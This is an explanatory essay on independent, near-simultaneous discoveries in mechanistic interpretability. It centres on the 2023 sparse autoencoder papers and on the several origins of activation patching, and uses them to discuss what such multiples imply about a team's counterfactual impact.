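# Independent simultaneous discoveries in mechanistic interpretability and what they imply about counterfactual impact

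## What is a simultaneous discovery, and what does counterfactual impact mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The field is needed because a working model therefore comes with no explanation of how it works. Separate groups independently developed several of the field's main methods at about the same time.

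The best-known case dates from the autumn of 2023, when two groups published nearly the same method within three weeks of each other. Both used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mostly at EleutherAI and other small research organisations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Within days, a member of the Cunningham team welcomed the overlap as a form of replication in a post titled *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). A reader replied that many teams were racing for easy results and that "no one team is critical". Another researcher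 later counted sparse autoencoders among the most important recent developments in the field and gave much of the credit to the Anthropic paper alone. The two may have been answering different questions, since the reader was considering what would have happened without a given team and the researcher was judging how much the result mattered.

### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-70M, one of the small models Cunningham and colleagues studied, has six layers and uses lists of 512 numbers.

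Each layer has two working parts. The attention part carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both parts read a token's current list of numbers, compute something from it, and add the result back to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with normalisation steps left out, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

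h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream once attention has made its addition. Because every part only adds, the final total is the initial list plus one contribution from each part, and a researcher can ask what any single part put in.

The MLP computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, then passes each sum through a simple function. In the original design, that function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each result is the output of one neuron in the MLP, and further weighted sums turn these outputs into the update that goes back to the stream. Activations are all the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, including the neurons' outputs and the contents of the residual stream. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

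### Features and superposition

Trying to understand a network by listing what each neuron responds to often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues examined, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

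Both 2023 papers therefore looked for a different unit, the feature. A list of 512 activations can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that represents one understandable property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean". How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the property is present. A neuron is the special case where the direction runs exactly along one axis. Barez and colleagues now use the word more broadly, to include curved structures as well as straight directions.

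Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with three feature directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1. Measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which becomes zero under a function that discards negative numbers. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without confusing them. If two features are active together, each reads as 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three are active together, they cancel and every measurement gives zero. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also explains why one neuron can respond to several features, since each neuron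 is an axis of the plane and several feature directions lie partly along it.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron, which either fires or stays silent, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it produces a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Whether it is true may matter less to the history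 of the field than its influence, because everyone who accepted it faced the same problem of recovering a large set of hidden directions from a smaller set of neurons.

### Multiples and singletons

In the standard vocabulary, which comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, a multiple is a discovery that two or more scientists or groups make separately, and a singleton is one that only a single scientist or group makes. Natural selection is a classic multiple. Charles Darwin had set out the theory in an unpublished essay of 1844 and was well into a book on it when, in June 1858, he received a letter from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace containing essentially the same theory. Darwin's friends presented texts by both men to the Linnean Society in London on 1 July. The two had corresponded before, but discoverers can know each other and still produce a multiple, as long as neither gets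 the idea from the other.

Multiples are common. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of some 150 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled by 1922. In 1961 he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a study of his thought). This stronger claim is hard to test, because a scientist who is a year away from a result usually stops on reading that somebody else has published it. A discovery with one known author may therefore have had several other people working towards it, or none.

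### Four kinds of overlap

People use "simultaneous discovery" for at least four situations, and each supports a different conclusion about what one team contributed.

In an independent near-tie, two groups publish versions of the same result within about a year of each other, and neither draws on the other's work. This case is the most informative because the later group's date gives a rough estimate of when the result would have appeared without the earlier group.

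A rediscovery happens when a group finds a result without knowing that somebody has already published it, often years before. Merton compares the earlier publication to a signal lost in the noise of a great information system, which someone has to send again. The idea that discoveries come in multiples was itself rediscovered. Merton names Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the many who had noticed it, and he complains that it kept returning without getting any further. The earlier author of a rediscovered result has priority, but if nobody was using the result, the later author may have had more impact.

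Two groups that publish similar results at nearly the same time may have influenced each other. They may have exchanged drafts, met at workshops or read each other's interim notes, and one may have started or hurried because of something it learned from the other. In that case, the later publication date is a poor guide to what would have happened without the earlier group, since the other group might have finished later or never started. Rivalry can also shorten the gap between publication dates. Merton describes scientists who publish prematurely to establish a claim, and two papers a few weeks apart may reflect a race to publish as much as equal progress.

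Variants share an idea but differ in method. Cunningham and colleagues applied their autoencoders mainly to the residual stream, while Bricken and colleagues applied theirs to the neurons inside an MLP. Whether this counts as one discovery or two depends on how finely we describe it, and almost any discovery can be classed as a multiple or a singleton by changing the level of detail. Either paper could largely replace the other as evidence that sparse autoencoders find understandable features in language models. But Cunningham and colleagues' paper would have been a weaker substitute for a researcher who needed to know how well the method works on MLP neurons.

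A single episode can also fit more than one of these descriptions. Bricken and colleagues wrote that others had "independently investigated" the sparse autoencoder approach. In a comparison from the Cunningham side, the writer says both teams followed the lead of the same earlier interim report, but admits not knowing how directly that report had inspired Anthropic. The teams could have worked independently of each other while drawing on a common source.

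### Counterfactual impact and speed-up

The counterfactual impact of a person, team or paper is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every statement about counterfactual impact is an estimate. Near-simultaneous discoveries attract attention because they seem to offer some evidence of it.

For discoveries, much of the difference a team makes is often in timing. A team's speed-up is the time between when its result arrived and when the result would have arrived without the team. A result can be very important even if one team's speed-up is small, and a small speed-up to a valuable result can still be well worth having. For example, if a vaccine saves a million lives a year and a rival laboratory would have had the same vaccine a week later, the first laboratory's speed-up saved about 19,000 lives.

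A team's impact can go beyond speeding up a discovery. Without the team, the replacement work might have been less thorough, harder for others to use, or unread. Impact also depends on whether we imagine removing a paper, which its authors could still write a month later, or removing the authors, along with everything else they would have done. Merton argued that others would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them all. On that view, a career can have a large counterfactual impact even if every discovery in it was a multiple.

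Near-ties also give biased evidence about what would have happened without the first discoverer. The historical record usually includes the scientists who solved a problem and omits those who tried and failed, so it does not show how many attempts a field needs before success becomes likely. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that a problem had become easy, whereas two in forty would suggest that the field was fortunate to get either. Merton concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had barely begun to identify.

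### Two readings of a near-tie

Merton thought that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Each of these conditions suggests a different reading of the interpretability cases.

One interpretation is that many capable people were working on the same problem and any of them might have solved it, so each team added little. The reader who saw a race for low-hanging fruit took this view. A stronger version, which Merton traced back a couple of centuries, holds that a simultaneous discovery proves all but one of its discoverers superfluous. He called that inference "logically air-tight and sociologically false" because it assumes that a discovery becomes part of shared scientific knowledge as soon as someone makes it. Many published findings go unnoticed, and a second version makes other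 scientists more likely to hear of the result and believe it. His objection gives more reason to credit the second team with impact than the first, and it leaves open whether either team made the result available much sooner.

The other reading gives more credit to upstream work, meaning the earlier results, tools and problem statements that later discoveries depend on. Two teams could finish together because others had already stated the problem clearly and built the tools they needed to solve it. Cunningham and colleagues say that they build on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, and they note that finding features in superposition is equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. If this reading is right, a near-tie is a sign that the earlier work was valuable, and much of the credit that seems to be lost when two teams finish together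 belongs to that work.

Both readings imply that each team that reached the result probably sped it up only a little, but they differ on whether anyone sped it up a lot. Deciding between them requires estimating how much later the result would have come if the upstream work had not been done but the same researchers had still been interested. A long delay would favour the upstream reading, and a short one would favour the reading that the field was simply crowded. The same test applies to the upstream work. If another group would soon have stated the problem or built the tool, the upstream work also brought the result forward only a little, and any large speed-up would have to come from even earlier work.

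## How did two groups arrive at sparse autoencoders in 2023?

Both 2023 teams published interim notes and thanked the people who commented on their drafts, so we can trace fairly closely who had read whose work. The record starts in December 2022 with a short report by a third group about a method simple enough to work through by hand.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, which is only useful if something stops it from copying the input straight through. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is limited to reconstructing each input from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. To train one, researchers run a language model over a large amount of text, save the activations at one point in the network for every token, and use those activations as the SAE's inputs. Training the SAE does not change the language model.

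The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives every dictionary feature a coefficient for the current input. It computes a weighted sum of the input's numbers, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where x is the list of activations, each row of M holds the weights for one feature, b holds the biases, and ReLU is the last step. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction f by its coefficient and adds up the results:

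x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make a loss as small as possible on average. The loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the sum of the squared differences between the input and the rebuilt version. The L1 penalty, on the right, is the sum of the coefficients times a constant α that the researcher chooses.

The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can usually rebuild the same input in many ways. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), but it also equals 2 times (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction loss is zero either way. The L1 penalty is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 with two features and 2 with one, so it favours the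 single feature. If the language model often produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can lower its loss by keeping a feature that points there.

Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly. However, finding the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard, as Bricken and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A count also changes in jumps, so it can't be used to train a model through small adjustments. The L1 penalty changes smoothly, but it makes the coefficients too small. If the autoencoder uses only (0.6, 0.8) in the example, with coefficient a, the loss is (2 − a)² + αa. This is smallest at a = 2 − α/2, so with α = 1 the coefficient would be 1.5 when the true strength is 2.

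Longer dictionary vectors can also lower the penalty without making the representation sparser. If the dictionary could contain the longer vector (6, 8), a coefficient of 0.2 would rebuild the same input with an L1 penalty of 0.2. Both 2023 teams prevented this by fixing the length of every feature vector at 1.

The encoder and decoder can also either share their weights or have separate ones. With shared (tied) weights, the encoder measures the input along the same directions that the decoder adds back. For (1.2, 1.6) the three measurements are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All are positive, so without biases the decoder would add all three features and output (2.4, 3.2), twice the input. Biases of −1.2 and −1.6 on the first two features would correct this, but the encoder would then miss those features when they appear more weakly in other inputs. With untied weights, the encoder can measure along different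 directions. If it uses (1, −0.75), (−4/3, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the same input gives 0, 0 and 2, which is the sparse description. Other inputs would still need biases, but the encoder can separate similar features more easily.

The 2026 paper *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* still presents sparse autoencoders with the same basic design of an encoder, a decoder, a reconstruction loss and a sparsity constraint.

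### From a toy result to two papers

In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as one way to recover overlapping features. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested roughly the simplest version available. They labelled their post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report.

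Their main experiment used artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of a real network and so nobody can check the learned features against them. They drew random directions to serve as true features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and built each data point by adding up a few of them. To imitate real activations, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to appear together. Then they trained autoencoders on the data. For each true feature, they found the learned feature closest to it in direction and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. They called the average of these cosines the mean max cosine similarity.

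The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely over nearly a tenfold range of L1 penalties, and with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true set. This surprised Sharkey and his co-authors a little. They had thought that an autoencoder might rebuild the data well while learning the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too small. A couple of other researchers they had spoken to had not expected the result either. At least for artificial data, nobody needed a sophisticated algorithm to recover the features.

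The results on a real language model were much weaker. The team trained a six-layer model with a residual stream of 256 numbers and applied autoencoders to its MLP activations. Because they did not know the model's true features, they relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features. This agreement had peaked at the right dictionary size in the artificial data, but it stayed low in the language model, and the team could not tell whether they had found the right settings. They published anyway so that others could build on the artificial-data result, although they doubted whether the method would ever be affordable for the largest models.

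Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up on 30 April 2023 with a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, reporting work they had done mainly in January and February. They had made the artificial problem harder, with 512 true features and eight times as many features as dimensions, and the language model much smaller, with a residual stream of 16 dimensions. The plots for the two kinds of data now looked far more alike, and the team suspected that they had not trained the earlier autoencoders for long enough. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to decimal points in inequalities. But in a random sample of 31 features, the team labelled six as polysemantic or possibly so. The last slide listed next steps, including four that Cunningham and colleagues carried out in their paper that September: using larger language models, comparing features with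 neurons and random directions, labelling features automatically, and editing single features.

*Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal notes by Anthropic's interpretability team, includes a short piece on dictionary learning whose first author is Trenton Bricken. The team wrote that earlier experiments had convinced it that solutions to superposition would not be "extremely low-hanging fruit". It was building infrastructure for a large, systematic study but did not yet have results on real models that it found persuasive. It had not settled on a method either. One note gives reasons to prefer the kind of autoencoder that Sharkey and colleagues had used over a full dictionary-learning algorithm, but adds that autoencoders had proved more fragile and more sensitive to their settings.

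Meanwhile, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith had started replicating Conjecture's work in public. On 2 June, they posted a replication of the artificial-data experiments with open code, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. By then, Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated those experiments. On 16 June, Cunningham and Riggs Smith reported in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) that the language-model results replicated too. Their six-layer model had a residual stream of 32 numbers and took about nine hours to train on four graphics cards.

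Their replication also corrected a mistake. In the original plots, the best L1 penalty seemed to depend on dictionary size, so researchers had to search for both settings together. Cunningham and Riggs Smith traced this pattern to a line of code that divided the penalty by the number of features. Once they removed that line, the same penalty worked for a broad range of dictionary sizes. They invited readers to join the project through an EleutherAI discussion thread and asked for a few thousand dollars to pay for automatic scoring of the features.

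Two more posts from the same project appeared in July. The first, on 5 July, tentatively reported more than 600 monosemantic features (features with a single meaning) in a small language model. The second, on 17 July, reported that sparse autoencoder features scored higher than the alternatives on an automatic test of interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues released the full paper on 15 September, about two months after its central claim became public, and Bricken and colleagues released theirs on 4 October.

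### How the two papers differed

Three days after Anthropic published its paper, Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, compared the two papers point by point in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The table follows his comparison and adds a few details from the papers.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | A one-layer model made for the study |
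| Parameters, leaving out the token tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers) | MLP neurons (512 numbers) |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | In the encoder only | In the encoder and decoder |
| Data for training the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | About 8 billion tokens |
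| Dead neurons | No special treatment | Resampling during training |
| Models for automatic scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |

Several of these differences follow from the choice of activations. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and makes it clear which direction is the feature. With tied weights, they saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on MLP activations.

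They also had trouble with dead neurons in the MLP layers. A dead neuron is an entry in the autoencoder's hidden layer that never becomes active, so the loss no longer depends on its weights and training cannot improve it. In the residual stream, a dictionary could be at least four times as large as the stream before features began to die. In the MLP layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer had neurons might have fewer than half of them active enough to score, although the early layers did better. That could leave fewer usable features than neurons, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

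At four points during training, Bricken and colleagues restarted dead autoencoder neurons, meaning those that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one toward an input chosen with probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favored inputs the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. In the run they studied most closely, only 168 of 4,096 features were dead at the end. Their untied encoder also seemed to help. Where several features had similar decoder directions, the corresponding encoder directions tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between the features, much as in the two-dimensional example.

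Cunningham and colleagues had not yet got the method to work reliably on MLPs, but they had identified the problem of dead features and two of the measures Anthropic was using against it. They report in an appendix that untied weights kept more MLP features alive, and that they planned to restart dead ones.

The difference in scale was harder to close. Huben's figures imply that Anthropic trained its autoencoder on about 800 times as much data as Cunningham and colleagues did. Their paper reports training on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, so the ratio varied between runs, but it was always above 100. Their runs each took less than an hour on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features look sharper and easier to interpret, though they judged this by eye.

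When a reader asked about tied weights, Huben replied that the available measures of interpretability were not yet reliable enough to show whether tied or untied weights were better. He did see a practical advantage in tying them. If a researcher subtracts a feature from an activation, a tied autoencoder removes the same direction from its reconstruction, whereas an untied one may remove a different direction.

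### What each team found

Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability with a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one 0. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and a feature with a vague description about actions scored −0.11.

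On average, the features scored well above individual neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). But the advantage shrank in later layers. In Pythia-70M, the features no longer outscored ICA directions by layer 4, and in the final layer they scored little better than any of the alternatives. The team suggested that later features might be more complex, or that they might be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

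A second experiment tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. The team took sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something, and copied each with a different name. They ran Pythia-410M on both versions, then replaced feature activations in the original run with those from the altered one, a few features at a time. Moving the predictions towards those for the altered sentence took fewer replacements with dictionary features than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But the sparser dictionaries also lost more information, so even replacing every feature left a larger gap between the resulting predictions and those for the altered sentence.

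That loss could be considerable. When the team replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the reconstruction left out much of what the model used to predict the next token.

Bricken and colleagues relied more on human judgement. Co-author Adam Jermyn gave each of 162 features and neurons a score out of 14, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, because a neuron with many meanings can seem to have only one if judged by its strongest activity alone. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automatic test, Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which tokens each would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features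 and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

They also examined a few features in depth, including one that responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it on made the model produce Arabic. No single neuron behaved this way. When the team trained a second language model from a different random start, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the original Arabic feature. The median correlation across features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

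To measure how much of the MLP the features accounted for, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%. These percentages use the model with its MLP removed as the baseline, which the team admits may be too easy a standard. They are not directly comparable to the rise in perplexity that Cunningham and colleagues reported, because that figure comes from a different model and from reconstructing the residual stream, which carries everything later layers receive.

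In a control experiment relevant to both papers, Anthropic shuffled its language model's weights, destroying what the model had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's on the automatic test of activity. Many of them responded to a single token, which makes a feature very easy to describe. Human scoring and the test on output tokens favoured the real model. A high automatic score alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters to the model, and the case for the September paper rests more on its replacement experiment than on its interpretability scores.

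Anthropic published a replication by Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, alongside its paper. Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the autoencoder's features were interpretable. However, more than half of all its features belonged to a cluster of very rarely active features that nearly all shared one encoder direction, and he could not explain what that direction meant. Researchers have since questioned the method more widely. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) critically surveys whether the method recovers true features and how useful they are.

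### How independent were the two groups?

No university appears among the September paper's affiliations, though people sometimes describe it as the work of an independent academic team. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs Smith listed EleutherAI, an open research collective, along with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Huben listed no affiliation. Lee Sharkey, the first author of the December 2022 report, listed Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. AI safety funders, including the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, provided most of the money, and OpenAI supplied credits for the automatic scoring. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, with Huben as first author, so "Huben et al." and "Cunningham et al." are the same work.

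Sharkey supervised the project, which built on his earlier report, so the September paper continued the work that began at Conjecture. This makes the word "independent" harder to defend. It is more difficult to determine how much the same work influenced Anthropic.

One connection between the two groups is Bricken, who is thanked for comments in Conjecture's December 2022 report and soon afterwards brought the same method into Anthropic. He had not yet joined Anthropic when the report came out, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that Anthropic was involved from the start. His CV lists him as a visiting researcher at the Redwood institute in Berkeley from September 2022 until January 2023, when he became a resident at Anthropic. According to the contributions statement in Anthropic's paper, he first implemented sparse autoencoders there and argued for using them.

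This does not prove that Bricken got the idea from Sharkey and colleagues' report. At Berkeley he was working with Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding, the older field from which the method comes. The two had written a paper with other colleagues showing that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. Sharkey and colleagues cited that work and tested it in an appendix, so ideas were moving in both directions. Bricken had the relevant knowledge before he saw their report, and Anthropic had already named dictionary learning as a possible solution. The report could, however, have given him evidence that a very simple autoencoder was enough.

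Anthropic's researchers gave the Conjecture team a substantial share of the credit. In May, they thanked Sharkey and colleagues for comments and used the similarity measure from the December report. In October, Bricken and colleagues described their autoencoder as similar to the one in that report, and said that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. These acknowledgments are probably the best evidence that the report mattered to Anthropic's researchers, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate another group's influence.

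They also give their own reasons for the choice. An autoencoder can handle very large datasets. It also resembles an MLP layer, so it is less likely to find features that the language model itself could not access. More powerful algorithms might extract patterns that are in the activations but that the model never uses. With these reasons, and with Bricken on the team, they might well have reached sparse autoencoders without the report, though perhaps after spending longer on the alternatives.

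The two groups were also in contact shortly before publication. Cunningham and colleagues thank Jermyn, one of the five core contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier versions of theirs. Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Ewart for detailed comments, and they cite the interim posts that the Cunningham team had published over the summer. Huben recalled that both teams were "pleasantly surprised" to learn of each other's work. If so, they must have learned of it well before the papers came out. Either team could have hurried or waited because of what it knew about the other, but the acknowledgements do not show whether either did.

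The experiments look much more separate. The teams used different language models, studied different activations and wrote their own code. They disagreed about tied weights, and Cunningham and colleagues were still looking for a way to deal with dead neurons in MLPs when Anthropic already had one that worked. If the groups had been sharing technical details freely, the September paper would probably have included Anthropic's solution. The agreement between their results is therefore good evidence that the method works as both describe, even though the decision to try it was not independent.

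In the terms of the previous section, the two papers are variants with a common source, and their authors knew of each other's work before publication. The papers come close to a near-tie in carrying out the research but not in choosing the method, so the 19 days between them are little evidence of how long Anthropic would have taken without the Conjecture report. In a later review of that report, Sharkey guessed that it had brought the research programme forward by between 0.1 and 4 months, but he did not explain how he arrived at the range. Much of the uncertainty is about whether Bricken would have argued for sparse autoencoders as early and as successfully without having seen them work on Conjecture's artificial data.

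## Why did activation patching appear several times under different names?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether their features affected a model's behaviour by inserting activations from one run of the model into another. This technique, activation patching, was more than three years old by then and had at least four names. Researchers had come to it from statistics, cognitive science and AI safety, and some did not know that others had found it first.

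### How activation patching works

Patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a language model handle the location of a landmark. The clean prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", which the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which calls for "Rome". The score is the model's raw output for "Paris" minus its raw output for "Rome", so a positive score means that the model prefers Paris. The experiment then has four steps:

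1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the score, say 3.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score, say −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from the altered numbers. Suppose the score is now 2.
4. Work out how much of the lost score the replacement restored:

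recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%.

Repeating the last two steps for every layer and token position produces a map of where the difference between the prompts matters. The percentages on the map need not add up to 100, because if one component passes information to another, restoring either may recover most of the score. The map also leaves out anything the two prompts share. For example, a component that recognises English text does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

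Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how far the score falls. They call this noising, and they call the four-step version denoising.

Before patching, many researchers relied on probes, small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Patching changes the information and measures the effect on the output, so it can also show that the network uses the information.

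### Two versions in April 2020

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, carry gender bias. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of the less stereotypical continuation ("he") by that of the more stereotypical one ("she"). Then they changed "nurse" to "man" and compared the ratios.

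To measure how much of the change passed through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

They ran similar experiments on attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. A randomly initialised model did not show this concentration, so training produced it.

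The other paper from that month, *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), studied how BERT, a language model from Google, decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without the "not" the implication runs the other way. A system could handle both cases by working out how "plants" and "flowers" are related, then reversing the implication if the sentences contain "not". The researchers wanted to know whether BERT had a reusable representation of that relation.

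The team took two examples and changed the first in two ways. In one version, they replaced its pair of words with the pair from the second example. In the other, they left the text alone and copied in an activation from BERT's run on the second example. If both changes led to the same prediction, and it differed from the original one, the activation apparently held the relation between the words. At one location in BERT's third layer, the team found a set of 98 examples in which the two predictions matched for every pair of examples, and smaller sets of 63, 47 and 37. If the predictions had matched at random half the time, a set of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely.

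The following year, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a general method and named the replacement step an interchange intervention. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, then matches each of the algorithm's variables to a location in the network. In the paper's example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at one location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), both the algorithm and the network give 6. The researcher then replaces the value of x + y with its value from a second input, (4, 5, 6). The algorithm now gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should also give 12 after the matching replacement. If the location held only x, the network would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the hypothesis would fail.

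### Causal tracing and causal scrubbing

In February 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a language model stores facts, and called their version causal tracing (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), which applies the method to common-sense judgements, describes its three runs. The clean run records the probability of the correct answer. The corrupted run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, such as "The Louvre". The third run keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one token and one layer. If the probability of the correct answer recovers, that activation probably carries information needed to recall the fact.

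Meng and colleagues also wanted to change what the model recalled. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites the weights of a single MLP. When they tried it at different layers and tokens, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results.

Later in 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing to test a complete hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The replacement step, which Redwood called resampling ablation, again takes an activation from a run on another input, but the method differs in which inputs it allows.

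In the addition example, causal scrubbing would take the activation for x + y only from inputs with the same sum as the original. For (1, 2, 3), one such input is (0, 3, 8). It would take the activation for z from an input that also has z = 3, such as (7, 7, 3). Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis would come from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still give 6. If the first location instead held only x, the answer would usually change.

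When one component feeds two later ones, causal scrubbing also treats it as two copies, so each later component can receive an activation from a different input. This tests combinations that ordinary patching cannot produce, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### How much the methods differed

The four procedures share one operation, but each group built something different around it.

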